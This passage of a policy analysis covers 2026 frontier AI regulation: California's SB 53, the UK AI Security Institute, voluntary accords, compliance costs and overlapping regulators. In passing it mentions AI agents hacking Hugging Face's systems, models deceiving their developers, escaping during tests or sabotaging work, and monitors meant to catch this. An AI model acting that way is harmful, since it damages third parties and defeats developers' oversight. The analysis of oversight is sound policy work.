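General law is also limited, because a lawsuit comes after the damage and a state can investigate only what it has heard about. Even a subpoena may produce little. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes California's complaint that OpenAI sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the state is right, it still didn't have a full list of the incidents four months after the attack.

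### OpenAI's proposal to strengthen SB 53

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It describes these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose the victim's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

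The monitoring duty would address an important weakness, since OpenAI didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face disclosed it. The word "could" would also let the law cover a dangerous attempt that failed. But the description requires both a breach of security and a threat to confidential information. If agents took over and defaced a public website without reaching private data, the event might not qualify.

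The quoted proposal also concerns monitoring, not reporting. If lawmakers adopted it without changing the definition of a critical safety incident, a company could detect another attack like the one in July and still argue that it didn't have to tell the state.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but accounts differ on whether it also opposed SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, says it lobbied against SB 53. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom didn't name the bill and instead warned about the cost of inconsistent state rules.

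Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, who thinks the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't easily afford the extra staff and technology. Lawmakers could avoid much of this effect by applying the duties only to developers above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. But a smaller company's agents could do just as much damage, so that exemption would leave another gap.

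OpenAI made its request in the final days of California's legislative session, and there is no sign that lawmakers amended SB 53 before the session ended. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

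## What do the UK's arrangements and voluntary commitments add to the laws?

Britain has no frontier AI law, and so none that required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. It relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which tests models when their developers agree. The commitments that leading developers made in Seoul in 2024 and an accord that six of them signed with President Trump in September 2026 are also voluntary. None of these arrangements has its own penalty. But a large developer can break the law by breaking one of these promises if it has written the promise into the framework that California requires it to publish.

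### Testing by agreement

California and New York officials learn about a model mainly from what its developer writes, whereas AISI's scientists can run the model themselves. Suppose Developer C states in its transparency report that users get past its biological safeguards in 2% of attempts. A state office can check that C published the report, but AISI can also test the safeguards to find out whether the 2% figure is right.

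AISI tests the most powerful models before release, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which reported in October that the government would give AISI another £120 million. None of the three state laws provides for officials to test a model before release.

The weakness is that C can stop cooperating whenever it likes. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will give access to new models before release or disclose incidents. It also doesn't guarantee that a company will act when AISI thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does. If AISI told C in May 2028 that its safeguards were too weak, C could still release the model on 1 June.

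If C then refused AISI access to its next model, its duties in Europe and the three states would stay the same. British officials would lose their independent check and know little more about the model than C chose to publish. They couldn't count on California or Illinois to share incident reports with them. A developer is most likely to withdraw when it expects unwelcome results, which is when testing would be most useful.

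British testing of American models seems to need the consent of the US government as well as the developer. On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Unless AISI had an exemption, its British staff couldn't have tested those models even if Anthropic was willing. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

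The United States has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, so some government testing would probably continue if a company left the British arrangement. American testing may also be less voluntary than it looks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in a newsletter, *The strongest AI bills yet*, that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They say this in passing and give no example of the government refusing a release.

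### Why Britain hasn't legislated

The British government has argued that regulators should control most AI at the point of use. In a parliamentary answer in January, AI minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to existing law on data protection, competition and equality (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). This approach suits a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications, because a regulator already supervises the bank, but not a model that escapes during a test, before anyone has put it to use.

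The summer's attacks increased the pressure for a law but did not produce one. On 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed its breach, a minister asked about AI legislation in the House of Lords responded by describing AISI's work and a bill on regulation for growth (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A day later, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would oppose a proposed ban but were exploring narrower national security measures. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

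The most concrete plan since then concerns the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The Cabinet Office says the government will explore using the bill and related rules to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported. The duty to report might fall on the hospital rather than the company that built the model, since the Cabinet Office promises to work out the details with "the operators who would need to deliver them". In that case the government would receive reports of attacks on essential services, but not of a model that deceived its developer in a San Francisco laboratory.

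The Commons committee wants to go much further, with a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could pause dangerous training, delay a release or suspend a service, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. AISI would remain separate and supply technical evidence. This separation may make developers more open with AISI's scientists, who couldn't penalise them, but developers would also know that the scientists' findings could reach the regulator.

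At the end of November Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. He also plans to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies next year, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. One aim of the compact is for developers to report incidents quickly, which for now he can only ask them to do.

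### What became of the Seoul commitments

Twenty companies eventually signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which came out of a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. They promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. CSIS counts the commitments among the lightest of the nine sets of rules and proposals it compares, and suggests that companies prefer flexible rules that leave decisions to them.

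*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then. The researchers, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

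The low scores are not entirely due to the field being young, because a company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each point would have scored 54%, three times the median. The largest difference was in governance. Eight of the twelve scored zero on having a senior officer responsible for risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

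Many of the promises were also hard to test because most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account. They scored only what the companies had written, so a company's practices could be better or worse than its document suggests.

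The three state laws require large developers to publish a framework, but none requires a company to stop when a risk passes a threshold. A promise to stop binds a company only if it is in the company's own framework. For signatories too small to be covered by the state laws, the Seoul commitments remain entirely voluntary.

### The White House accord

The newest voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, signed by Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Microsoft and Amazon, which published frameworks after the Seoul summit, are not among the six companies.

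Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, in particular to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to set standards among themselves.

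On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They must have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance review by the same date.

If the companies meet these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois's audit rules begin. The accord's audit will also be more useful, because it assesses whether the controls work as intended, while the Illinois audit mainly checks procedure. The accord's auditor should therefore fail a monitoring system that catches almost nothing, even though that system might pass the Illinois audit.

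The two audits will use much of the same evidence, such as test records and monitoring logs, so companies will duplicate some work from 2028. But an Illinois auditor's report goes to two state authorities and, in redacted form, to the public, while the accord's auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. If the accord's auditor found in March 2027 that C's monitoring had missed half of the attempted break-ins in a test, that result would not reach a regulator through any of the accord's four layers.

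Critics object mainly to the lack of enforcement. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signatories wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord leaves room for later regulation but that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". In October, his administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Congress has passed no law that sets a deadline for those reports or a penalty for failing to file them.

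### When a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty

A voluntary commitment to the UK can become enforceable in California. Suppose Developer C promises AISI 20 business days with every new model before release. If C makes that promise only in a letter to the British government, it faces no legal penalty for breaking it. If C also includes the promise in the framework it publishes under California's law, and then gives AISI only five days, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

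The same would happen if C's framework included the accord's outside audit. From 2028, when all three states' framework rules apply, breaking one promise could lead to three lawsuits.

The case for this system is that it makes companies' promises more believable, because a company that accepts a penalty for breaking its word has a reason to keep it. Employees can point to the document when a manager wants to skip a test. The state also doesn't have to know the best way to test a model for dangerous abilities, because it lets the company choose a method and then holds the company to it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as one under which companies design their own practices and public bodies verify what they claim.

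The case against it is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The table shows three ways C could write about outside testing in its framework.

| Wording in C's framework | What the state would have to prove |
|---|---|
| "Outside testers will have 20 business days with each new model before release" | That they had fewer than 20 |
| "Outside testers will have adequate time" | That the time was inadequate, probably with expert witnesses on both sides |
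| "We may consider outside testing where appropriate" | Almost nothing could count as a breach |

If C raised its framework to the 54% that Stelling and colleagues consider achievable, three attorneys general could enforce many more promises against it. A less careful competitor with a vague framework would face less risk of enforcement from them.

Both arguments depend on the penalty being large enough to influence a company, which is doubtful. C earns $10 billion a year, or about $1.1 million an hour. If keeping a promise meant delaying a profitable release by a week, a $1 million penalty would hardly affect the decision. The total could be much higher if each missed test counted as a separate violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what a violation is. C might worry more about a lawsuit, since its internal messages could come out in open court.

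Stelling and colleagues found the vague wording in frameworks written before California's penalties began in January 2026, so the penalties can't explain all of it. Researchers could test whether the penalties have made the wording vaguer by scoring the frameworks again and comparing companies that California's law covers with companies it doesn't.

California can limit the incentive by deciding how much detail a framework needs. Singer and colleagues list this among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53. If every large developer had to state how much time outside testers get, C would gain nothing by leaving the number out.

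### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over such a promise began five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety policy. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definite evidence the model had reached that level.

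The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework and therefore California's law. It argued that a High rating for cybersecurity required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging work or hiding what it can do. OpenAI hadn't put those safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said the model hadn't shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed. It said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

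The dispute gives some support to the argument for credibility. OpenAI's promise was specific enough for an outside group to check against a release, and the law allowed that group to allege that OpenAI had acted illegally, not just that it had broken a promise. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it read its own rule. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate" safeguards in its framework, the Midas Project would have had very little basis for a complaint.

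But OpenAI's defence also shows how a company can benefit from ambiguity. OpenAI wrote the rule, applied it and then explained what it had meant. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning of the published words, since the public can't know what a company intended, or it might accept a reasonable explanation from the people who wrote them. The Midas Project can't ask a court to decide under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can sue. From 2028, an Illinois auditor facing a similar dispute would have to choose an interpretation before saying whether the company had substantially complied.

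OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by clarifying the sentence before the release. The penalties encourage a company to make its rule more precise, which would help readers, but they also encourage it to replace the rule with a vaguer one.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. If it couldn't build the safeguards in time, it would have to pause. Anthropic openly removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

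Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would carry on and determine how fast AI advanced. It also said that one company could not achieve some of the old policy's strongest safeguards alone, and that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In place of the pledge, the company promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

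The change came less than eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, but that timing isn't evidence that the law caused it, because Anthropic's reasons would apply just as well without the law.

The case shows a limit on how far the law can make companies' promises credible. SB 53 can penalise a company for breaking a promise in its framework, but it lets the company withdraw the promise first. A pledge to pause matters most when the company has the most to lose by pausing, and the company can anticipate that moment. The law does make it harder to drop a promise quietly, because a developer must publish and explain any material change to its framework. Stelling and colleagues had found that companies weakened some earlier commitments without a clear explanation, so outsiders could not tell whether a change was a sensible revision or a retreat.

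It is harder to say whether Anthropic's new promise is worse. A promise the company would have broken under pressure was worth less than it appeared, and replacing it with one the company expects to keep is more honest. But the new condition depends on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk against their rivals, standards can fall across the industry. Each company can continue because the others do, even if all of them would prefer to stop.

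SB 53 holds each company only to the promises in its own framework, so enforcing those frameworks can't solve that problem. Anthropic would need to know that OpenAI, Google and xAI had to pause under the same conditions, and no state law requires any of them to.

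## Does compliance work take people away from safety work?

Few people know how to test whether a model can help make a pathogen or evade its monitors. At Developer C, these specialists may also have to write up the results for each regime, check the lawyers' summaries and answer regulators' questions. If C can't find more of them, each added regime leaves them less time for testing.

Compliance work takes people away from safety work only if it falls on people C can't easily replace, and if those people would otherwise have been making models safer. Regulation can be expensive without having this effect, since C can easily pay for more lawyers. A specialist who writes a report instead of preparing a product launch also takes no time away from safety work.

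### When the work has to be done

Some compliance work is done only once. C's lawyers have to read each law, decide which duties apply, and set up a way to track incidents, and the specialists help write the first framework. Most of this work ends after the first year unless the law changes. A company that started preparing for New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025 would have had to redo part of it in March 2026, when the state replaced the text.

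Other compliance work recurs with each model release, quarter or year. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called SB 53's three-month schedule for internal-use summaries unnecessary, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A company can choose another reasonable schedule, which weakens the objection.

Incident reporting takes the fewest hours, but it takes them when engineers are hardest to spare. Suppose six of C's engineers understand the monitoring system that a model has just deceived. If two of them spend the first day helping with reports, C loses about 24 hours of work, which is trivial over a year, but it also loses a third of the people who could be containing the problem that day.

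The same business groups complained that California's 15-day deadline left no time for an investigation, since a company may not know all the facts by then. Most of that complaint is resolved because the first report can be short and amended later, but the lawyers still need the engineers' help to decide whether the event counts under each law.

### How much work can a company reuse?

Suppose C needs 1,000 hours a year to comply with one regime and can reuse 80% of that work for each additional regime. (These figures are invented.) The second and third regimes add 200 hours each, so all three take 1,400 hours a year instead of 3,000.

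More generally, if one regime costs *H* hours, there are *n* regimes, and C can reuse a share *r* of the work, then:

total hours = *H* × [1 + (*n* − 1) × (1 − *r*)]

| Share of work C can reuse | Two regimes | Three regimes | Four regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,100 hours | 1,200 hours | 1,300 hours |
| 80% | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 20% | 1,800 | 2,600 | 3,400 |
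| None | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

The number of laws can matter less than how much they differ. If a new state copied the existing template closely enough for C to reuse 90% of its work, C would need another 100 hours. If an existing state instead rewrote its definitions so that C could reuse only 30% of its work there, down from 80%, C would need another 500 hours, as many as for five new states with copied laws.

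Reuse also varies between regimes, because the three states' documents resemble one another more than they resemble the EU's. If compliance takes 1,000 hours for California, and a company can reuse 90% of that work for each of New York and Illinois and 50% for the EU, the total is 1,700 hours, of which New York and Illinois add only 200. This leaves out the Illinois audit, which is mostly new work.

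The formula probably underestimates the time reuse takes, because someone also has to check C's documents against one another for contradictions. The number of pairs to compare rises from one with two documents to six with four, so at 20 hours a pair, four regimes would add 120 hours. Specialists would have to do much of this checking, since a lawyer may not see that two descriptions of the same test imply different results.

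The effect on testing depends on who does the compliance work. Say C has ten specialists who each work 1,800 hours a year. If they did all 1,400 hours for three regimes themselves, they would lose about 8% of their time. If lawyers and technical writers did three-quarters of the work, the specialists would lose 350 hours, or about 2%.

However, compliance work can take a larger share of the specialists' time in some months than it does on average over the year. The ten specialists together have about 1,500 hours in the month before a release. If 300 of their 350 compliance hours fell in that month, they would lose a fifth of their testing time while C was deciding whether the model was safe to sell.

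### What companies and legislators have said

The documents from the debate over SB 53 don't provide real figures for developers' compliance costs. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for the floor vote, estimates the state's costs in some detail, including about $1,000 for each hour of courtroom time, but gives no estimate for developers.

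The analysis does quote an argument about diversion, from the Chamber of Progress, an industry association that opposed SB 53. The association said the bill demanded "an impractical level of detailed planning and documentation" for every conceivable misuse. It argued that developers would have to spend time on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms, and that small companies would have less left for innovation.

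This is a different claim from the one about testers. Much of what safety specialists do is prepare for risks that haven't yet caused harm, so the association was partly objecting to safety work itself. It also didn't estimate the hours involved, and part of its letter addressed an earlier draft of the law with a threshold based on computing costs. The final law exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from most of the duties the association complained about.

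OpenAI made a more careful case against duplication in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Newsom from its chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2025). Lehane asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He argued that the Code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering, and that federal and European bodies could carry out tests a state couldn't, including those that need sensitive information and national security expertise.

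Lehane's main concerns were consistency and American competitiveness. He didn't claim that state laws took OpenAI's safety staff away from testing, and he gave no figures for hours or money. In a post introducing the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety", which could be true even if testers did no compliance paperwork.

A year later, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53, which Quiroz-Gutierrez remarks went against the usual assumption that companies want fewer rules. The request is compatible with the letter, which objected to doing similar work twice, because the later proposal was for more safety work. But if OpenAI's specialists had no time to spare, it would be odd for the company to volunteer them for more work.

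In a letter supporting SB 53, which the Assembly committee reproduces, Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic had a reason to say so, because a law that resembles a company's existing practices costs that company less than it costs a rival with weaker ones. But readers can easily check the claim against the frameworks and system cards that companies had already published.

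None of these statements shows how many hours a law takes from testing. To find out, a developer would need to record how its specialists spend their time before and after a new law takes effect. It could compare the months on either side of January 2027, when two of the state laws take effect. It would have to allow for the timing of model releases, which can change a tester's workload far more than writing a quarterly summary does.

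### The evidence from cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is a closer comparison than most industries because its specialists are also scarce and their employers often answer to several regulators. In August 2023 the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked the public about overlapping security rules. Its *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) describes the 86 responses, totalling more than 2,000 pages. They came from 11 of the 16 sectors the US government treats as critical infrastructure, as well as from trade associations, nonprofits and research organisations.

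The most relevant figure comes from the response by the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, which wrote that many chief information security officers in its sector reported spending between 30% and "upwards of 50 percent" of their time on regulatory compliance. Many other respondents said that complying with several sets of rules for the same risk had reduced what they spent on their security programmes, but they did not measure the effect.

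The council's figure is a claim by the regulated industry about itself. The government relayed it without measuring anything, and said its summaries of the responses didn't represent its own views. It had asked about problems with overlapping rules, so organisations without a problem had little reason to write in. Many respondents were membership bodies whose members would save money if the government cut the rules. The claim is also only about "many" security chiefs, so the typical one could spend 40% of the week on compliance or 15%.

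OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity regulation harmonization need to be done correctly not quickly* reports that a senior official at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the share for the financial sector at about 30–40%. This gives some support to the lower end of the council's range, but the official may have got the number from the same industry.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much time duplication wastes, because it covers all compliance, including work a bank would do under a single good law. In the invented example with three regimes and 80% reuse, 400 of the 1,400 hours, or about 29%, come from having more than one regime. If the same share applied to a security chief who spent 40% of her time on compliance, duplication would take about 11% of her time. With only 50% reuse, it would take 20%.

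Some of those compliance hours also improve security. If a regulator requires a bank to control who can log in to its payment system, the security chief who arranges this is doing compliance and security work at once. Dealing with regulators is also a bigger part of a chief's job than an engineer's, so a chief could spend half her time on compliance while her engineers who look for weaknesses spend very little.

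Frontier developers also have fewer overlapping rules to follow than a large bank, and the three state laws are unusually similar. The cybersecurity evidence makes it plausible that overlapping laws could take a substantial share of senior people's time at AI companies, but using 30% or 50% in an estimate for AI testers would be a mistake.

Not all respondents wanted less security regulation. The Aerospace Industries Association said it had "no desire to reduce cybersecurity measures" but wanted to avoid repeated audits and changes to its systems for each agency. This is the most persuasive version of the complaint because it separates the security measures from the duplicated work.

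### How the laws can help safety staff

Companies would do much of the work in the first regime without any law. CSIS says the state laws that passed "mirror industrial practice", and a nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 53 told legislators that the bill's duties were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. If C was already spending 700 of its first 1,000 hours on a voluntary framework and system cards, California's law adds only 300 hours. New York and Illinois, at 80% reuse, together add another 400.

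In that case the laws together add 700 hours, more than half of them from repetition. The argument that the laws codify existing practice is therefore a much weaker defence of the third law than of the first. C may have been publishing a system card anyway, but it wouldn't have filed the same summary with three state offices for its own benefit.

Anthropic added that without SB 53, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If that is right, a fair comparison would weigh the time a testing team spends on paperwork against the chance that the team would be smaller without the law.

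According to Zacherl's copy of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories commit to giving "appropriate resources" to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. They also commit to resourcing their incident-reporting process in proportion to the severity of the incident and the model's part in it. If C's testers were so busy with documents that they skipped tests, the AI Office could ask whether C was keeping the first commitment.

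The weakness is the word "appropriate", because C could say that eight testers were enough, and an official who had never run such a team might find it hard to disagree. Even with the money, C would also need time to find or train experienced people. But it can hire a technical writer within weeks, and that alone would free some of its testers' time.

The Code also limits some of the repetition. A signatory can refer in its model report to information it has already given the AI Office, and it can write one report for several models if their risk assessments only make sense together. Smaller companies can give less detail. These provisions save work within Europe, but they don't let C submit a California filing instead.

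Legal duties can also help safety staff in disagreements with their managers. Suppose a tester at C wants two more weeks to examine a model, but the head of sales wants to release it on Friday. Without a law, the tester has only an opinion to set against a revenue target. Under the state laws, the tester can point out that if C releases the model on Friday, it will have to publish a summary of an unfinished risk assessment or leave out something important.

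California also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a serious danger or a breach of the act. These are the same specialists whose time the critics worry about. A large developer must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and update them every month on the investigation. Legislators removed the protections for contractors before passing the bill, so an outside tester who finds the same danger has less protection.

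Some compliance writing is itself safety work. A tester who has to explain why a result shows that a model is acceptably safe may discover that the team tested last month's version. Writing a new explanation for a different kind of regulator might expose another mistake, but copying the same explanation into a third state's form almost certainly won't. An hour of compliance work therefore does less for safety as the regimes become more repetitive, even though each additional filing also takes less work.

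Penalties can undo part of this benefit. The three business groups said SB 53 imposed a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before being fined. They overstated the danger, because $1 million is the maximum and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. But a nervous legal department might still make a tester check every sentence repeatedly, especially if three attorneys general could sue over a mistake.

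### Regulators are short of people too

The value of these documents depends partly on whether the people who receive them can understand them. In mid-2026 the EU's AI Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, gave the figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. She said most of these staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and the EU's cybersecurity agency provides further support.

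Forty people is a respectable number for a new regulator, but their workload is heavy. If ten companies each had two models that required a new report every six months, the unit would receive 40 long reports a year, about one per employee. The same people might also have to examine frameworks, respond to incidents and decide which models the unit should test itself.

California has far fewer people for this work. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services to set up its systems for incident reports and internal-use summaries. It also lists three positions and $668,000 for the office to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. The governor's budget proposed both, and the agenda recommended approving them in May.

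The state's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year. When the department estimated its needs in 2025, it planned to hire attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, and to pay outside consultants. These people can check whether C published its framework and take C to court if it broke a promise, but they would probably need outside help to judge whether C's test for biological risk was any good.

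This supports Lehane's point that states can't match the most advanced federal and European testing, although SB 53 doesn't ask California to test models. Two people could read a few dozen summaries a year. If they found something alarming in one, they would have to ask C to explain it, and the question would go to the same specialists. A regulator with more expertise could ask fewer and better questions, so understaffing at a public office can also take up the time of the developer's testers.

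Each new office also has to recruit experts. If New York's DIGIT hires five people who have tested frontier models, some may come from developers, the AI Office or Britain's AISI. They could still do useful safety work in Albany, perhaps with less pressure to approve a release, but their former colleagues would have to take over their old work. DIGIT can charge developers for its running costs, while California's positions depend on the state's general fund, so New York may find it easier than California to pay its experts.

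## When does a second regulator add protection, and when does it weaken the first?

Any regulator can misread a report, and if no other office received it, probably nobody will notice the mistake. That is a reason to have several regulators, even though spreading a small number of experts over them looks wasteful.

Martin Landau of the City University of New York made the classic case for overlapping public agencies in 1969. He told a story about a plane that had rudder trouble in flight. The pilot landed safely using other features of the plane, and said afterwards that the danger hadn't been as great as it seemed. Landau explained that a commercial airliner is "a very redundant system", and he thought public administration could become reliable in the same way.

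Suppose a regulator catches 80% of dangerous failures, meaning that it finds out about them, understands them and acts in time. If a second, equally good regulator works independently, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of failures, so together they catch 96%. Three such regulators would catch 99.2%.

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains how much aviation depends on this calculation. US officials want each safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is too long to test. But if two independent parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, engineers can multiply the two figures to get a 1 in 100 million chance that both fail.

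False alarms add up as well. If each regulator wrongly investigates 10% of harmless events, two independent regulators will between them investigate 19%.

The 96% figure is based on the assumptions that the regulators' mistakes are unrelated and that each works as hard as it would alone. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, questioned both assumptions. He was writing about American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to add guards. He warned that more guards could make the sites less secure, because a single cause could make several safeguards fail together, guards could shirk and rely on each other, and people who feel protected could take more risks.

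### When both regulators miss the same failure

The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two identical guidance computers on its first flight in 1996. The software in one produced a number too big for the system, so that computer shut down and the other took over. According to Downer, the second computer shut down for the same reason a few milliseconds later. The rocket veered off course and broke up. The backup computer could protect against a broken wire, but not against a fault in the software that both computers shared.

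Two regulators can miss the same failures for the same reason. Suppose each misses 20 failures in every 100, and a common cause, such as a definition that excludes them, makes both miss the same 10. Each also misses 10 of the remaining 90, or one in nine. If those misses are independent, both regulators miss about one of the 90. Together they miss about 11 failures and catch about 89%.

In general, if each regulator misses a share *m* of failures, and a share *s* of all failures escapes both for a common reason, then:

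share that both miss = *s* + (*m* − *s*)² ÷ (1 − *s*)

The table uses the same reasoning for larger groups. Each regulator catches 80% alone.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two regulators | Three regulators | Upper limit, with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| A quarter | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Half | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| Three-quarters | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| All | 80% | 80% | 80% |

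Once half of the misses share a cause, a third regulator adds about one percentage point. A hundred more would add almost nothing.

The common cause can also lie in maintenance. Downer describes a Lockheed airliner that lost several engines on one flight because the same workers had serviced all three and left the same seals out of each. Airlines that fly twin-engined planes over wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

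Engineers also try to make backups different. An aircraft can measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and GPS, so a fault in one is less likely to affect the others. Experiments suggest that systems with varied backups are safer than those with identical ones, but less safe than those with fully independent ones. Regulators could similarly differ in their definitions, the kinds of evidence they use and the training of their staff.

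### When each regulator leaves the work to the other

Two regulators who know about each other may both do less. If each relaxes from catching 80% of failures to catching 50%, the pair catches 1 − 0.5² = 75%, which is less than one regulator caught alone. To find the break-even point, set the share that both miss equal to 20%:

(1 − *p*)² = 0.2, so *p* ≈ 55%

Two regulators are better than one only if each still catches more than 55% of problems. If half of their misses have a common cause, that threshold rises to about 67%. Regulators with the same blind spots can therefore relax much less than regulators with different ones before the pair does worse than a single regulator.

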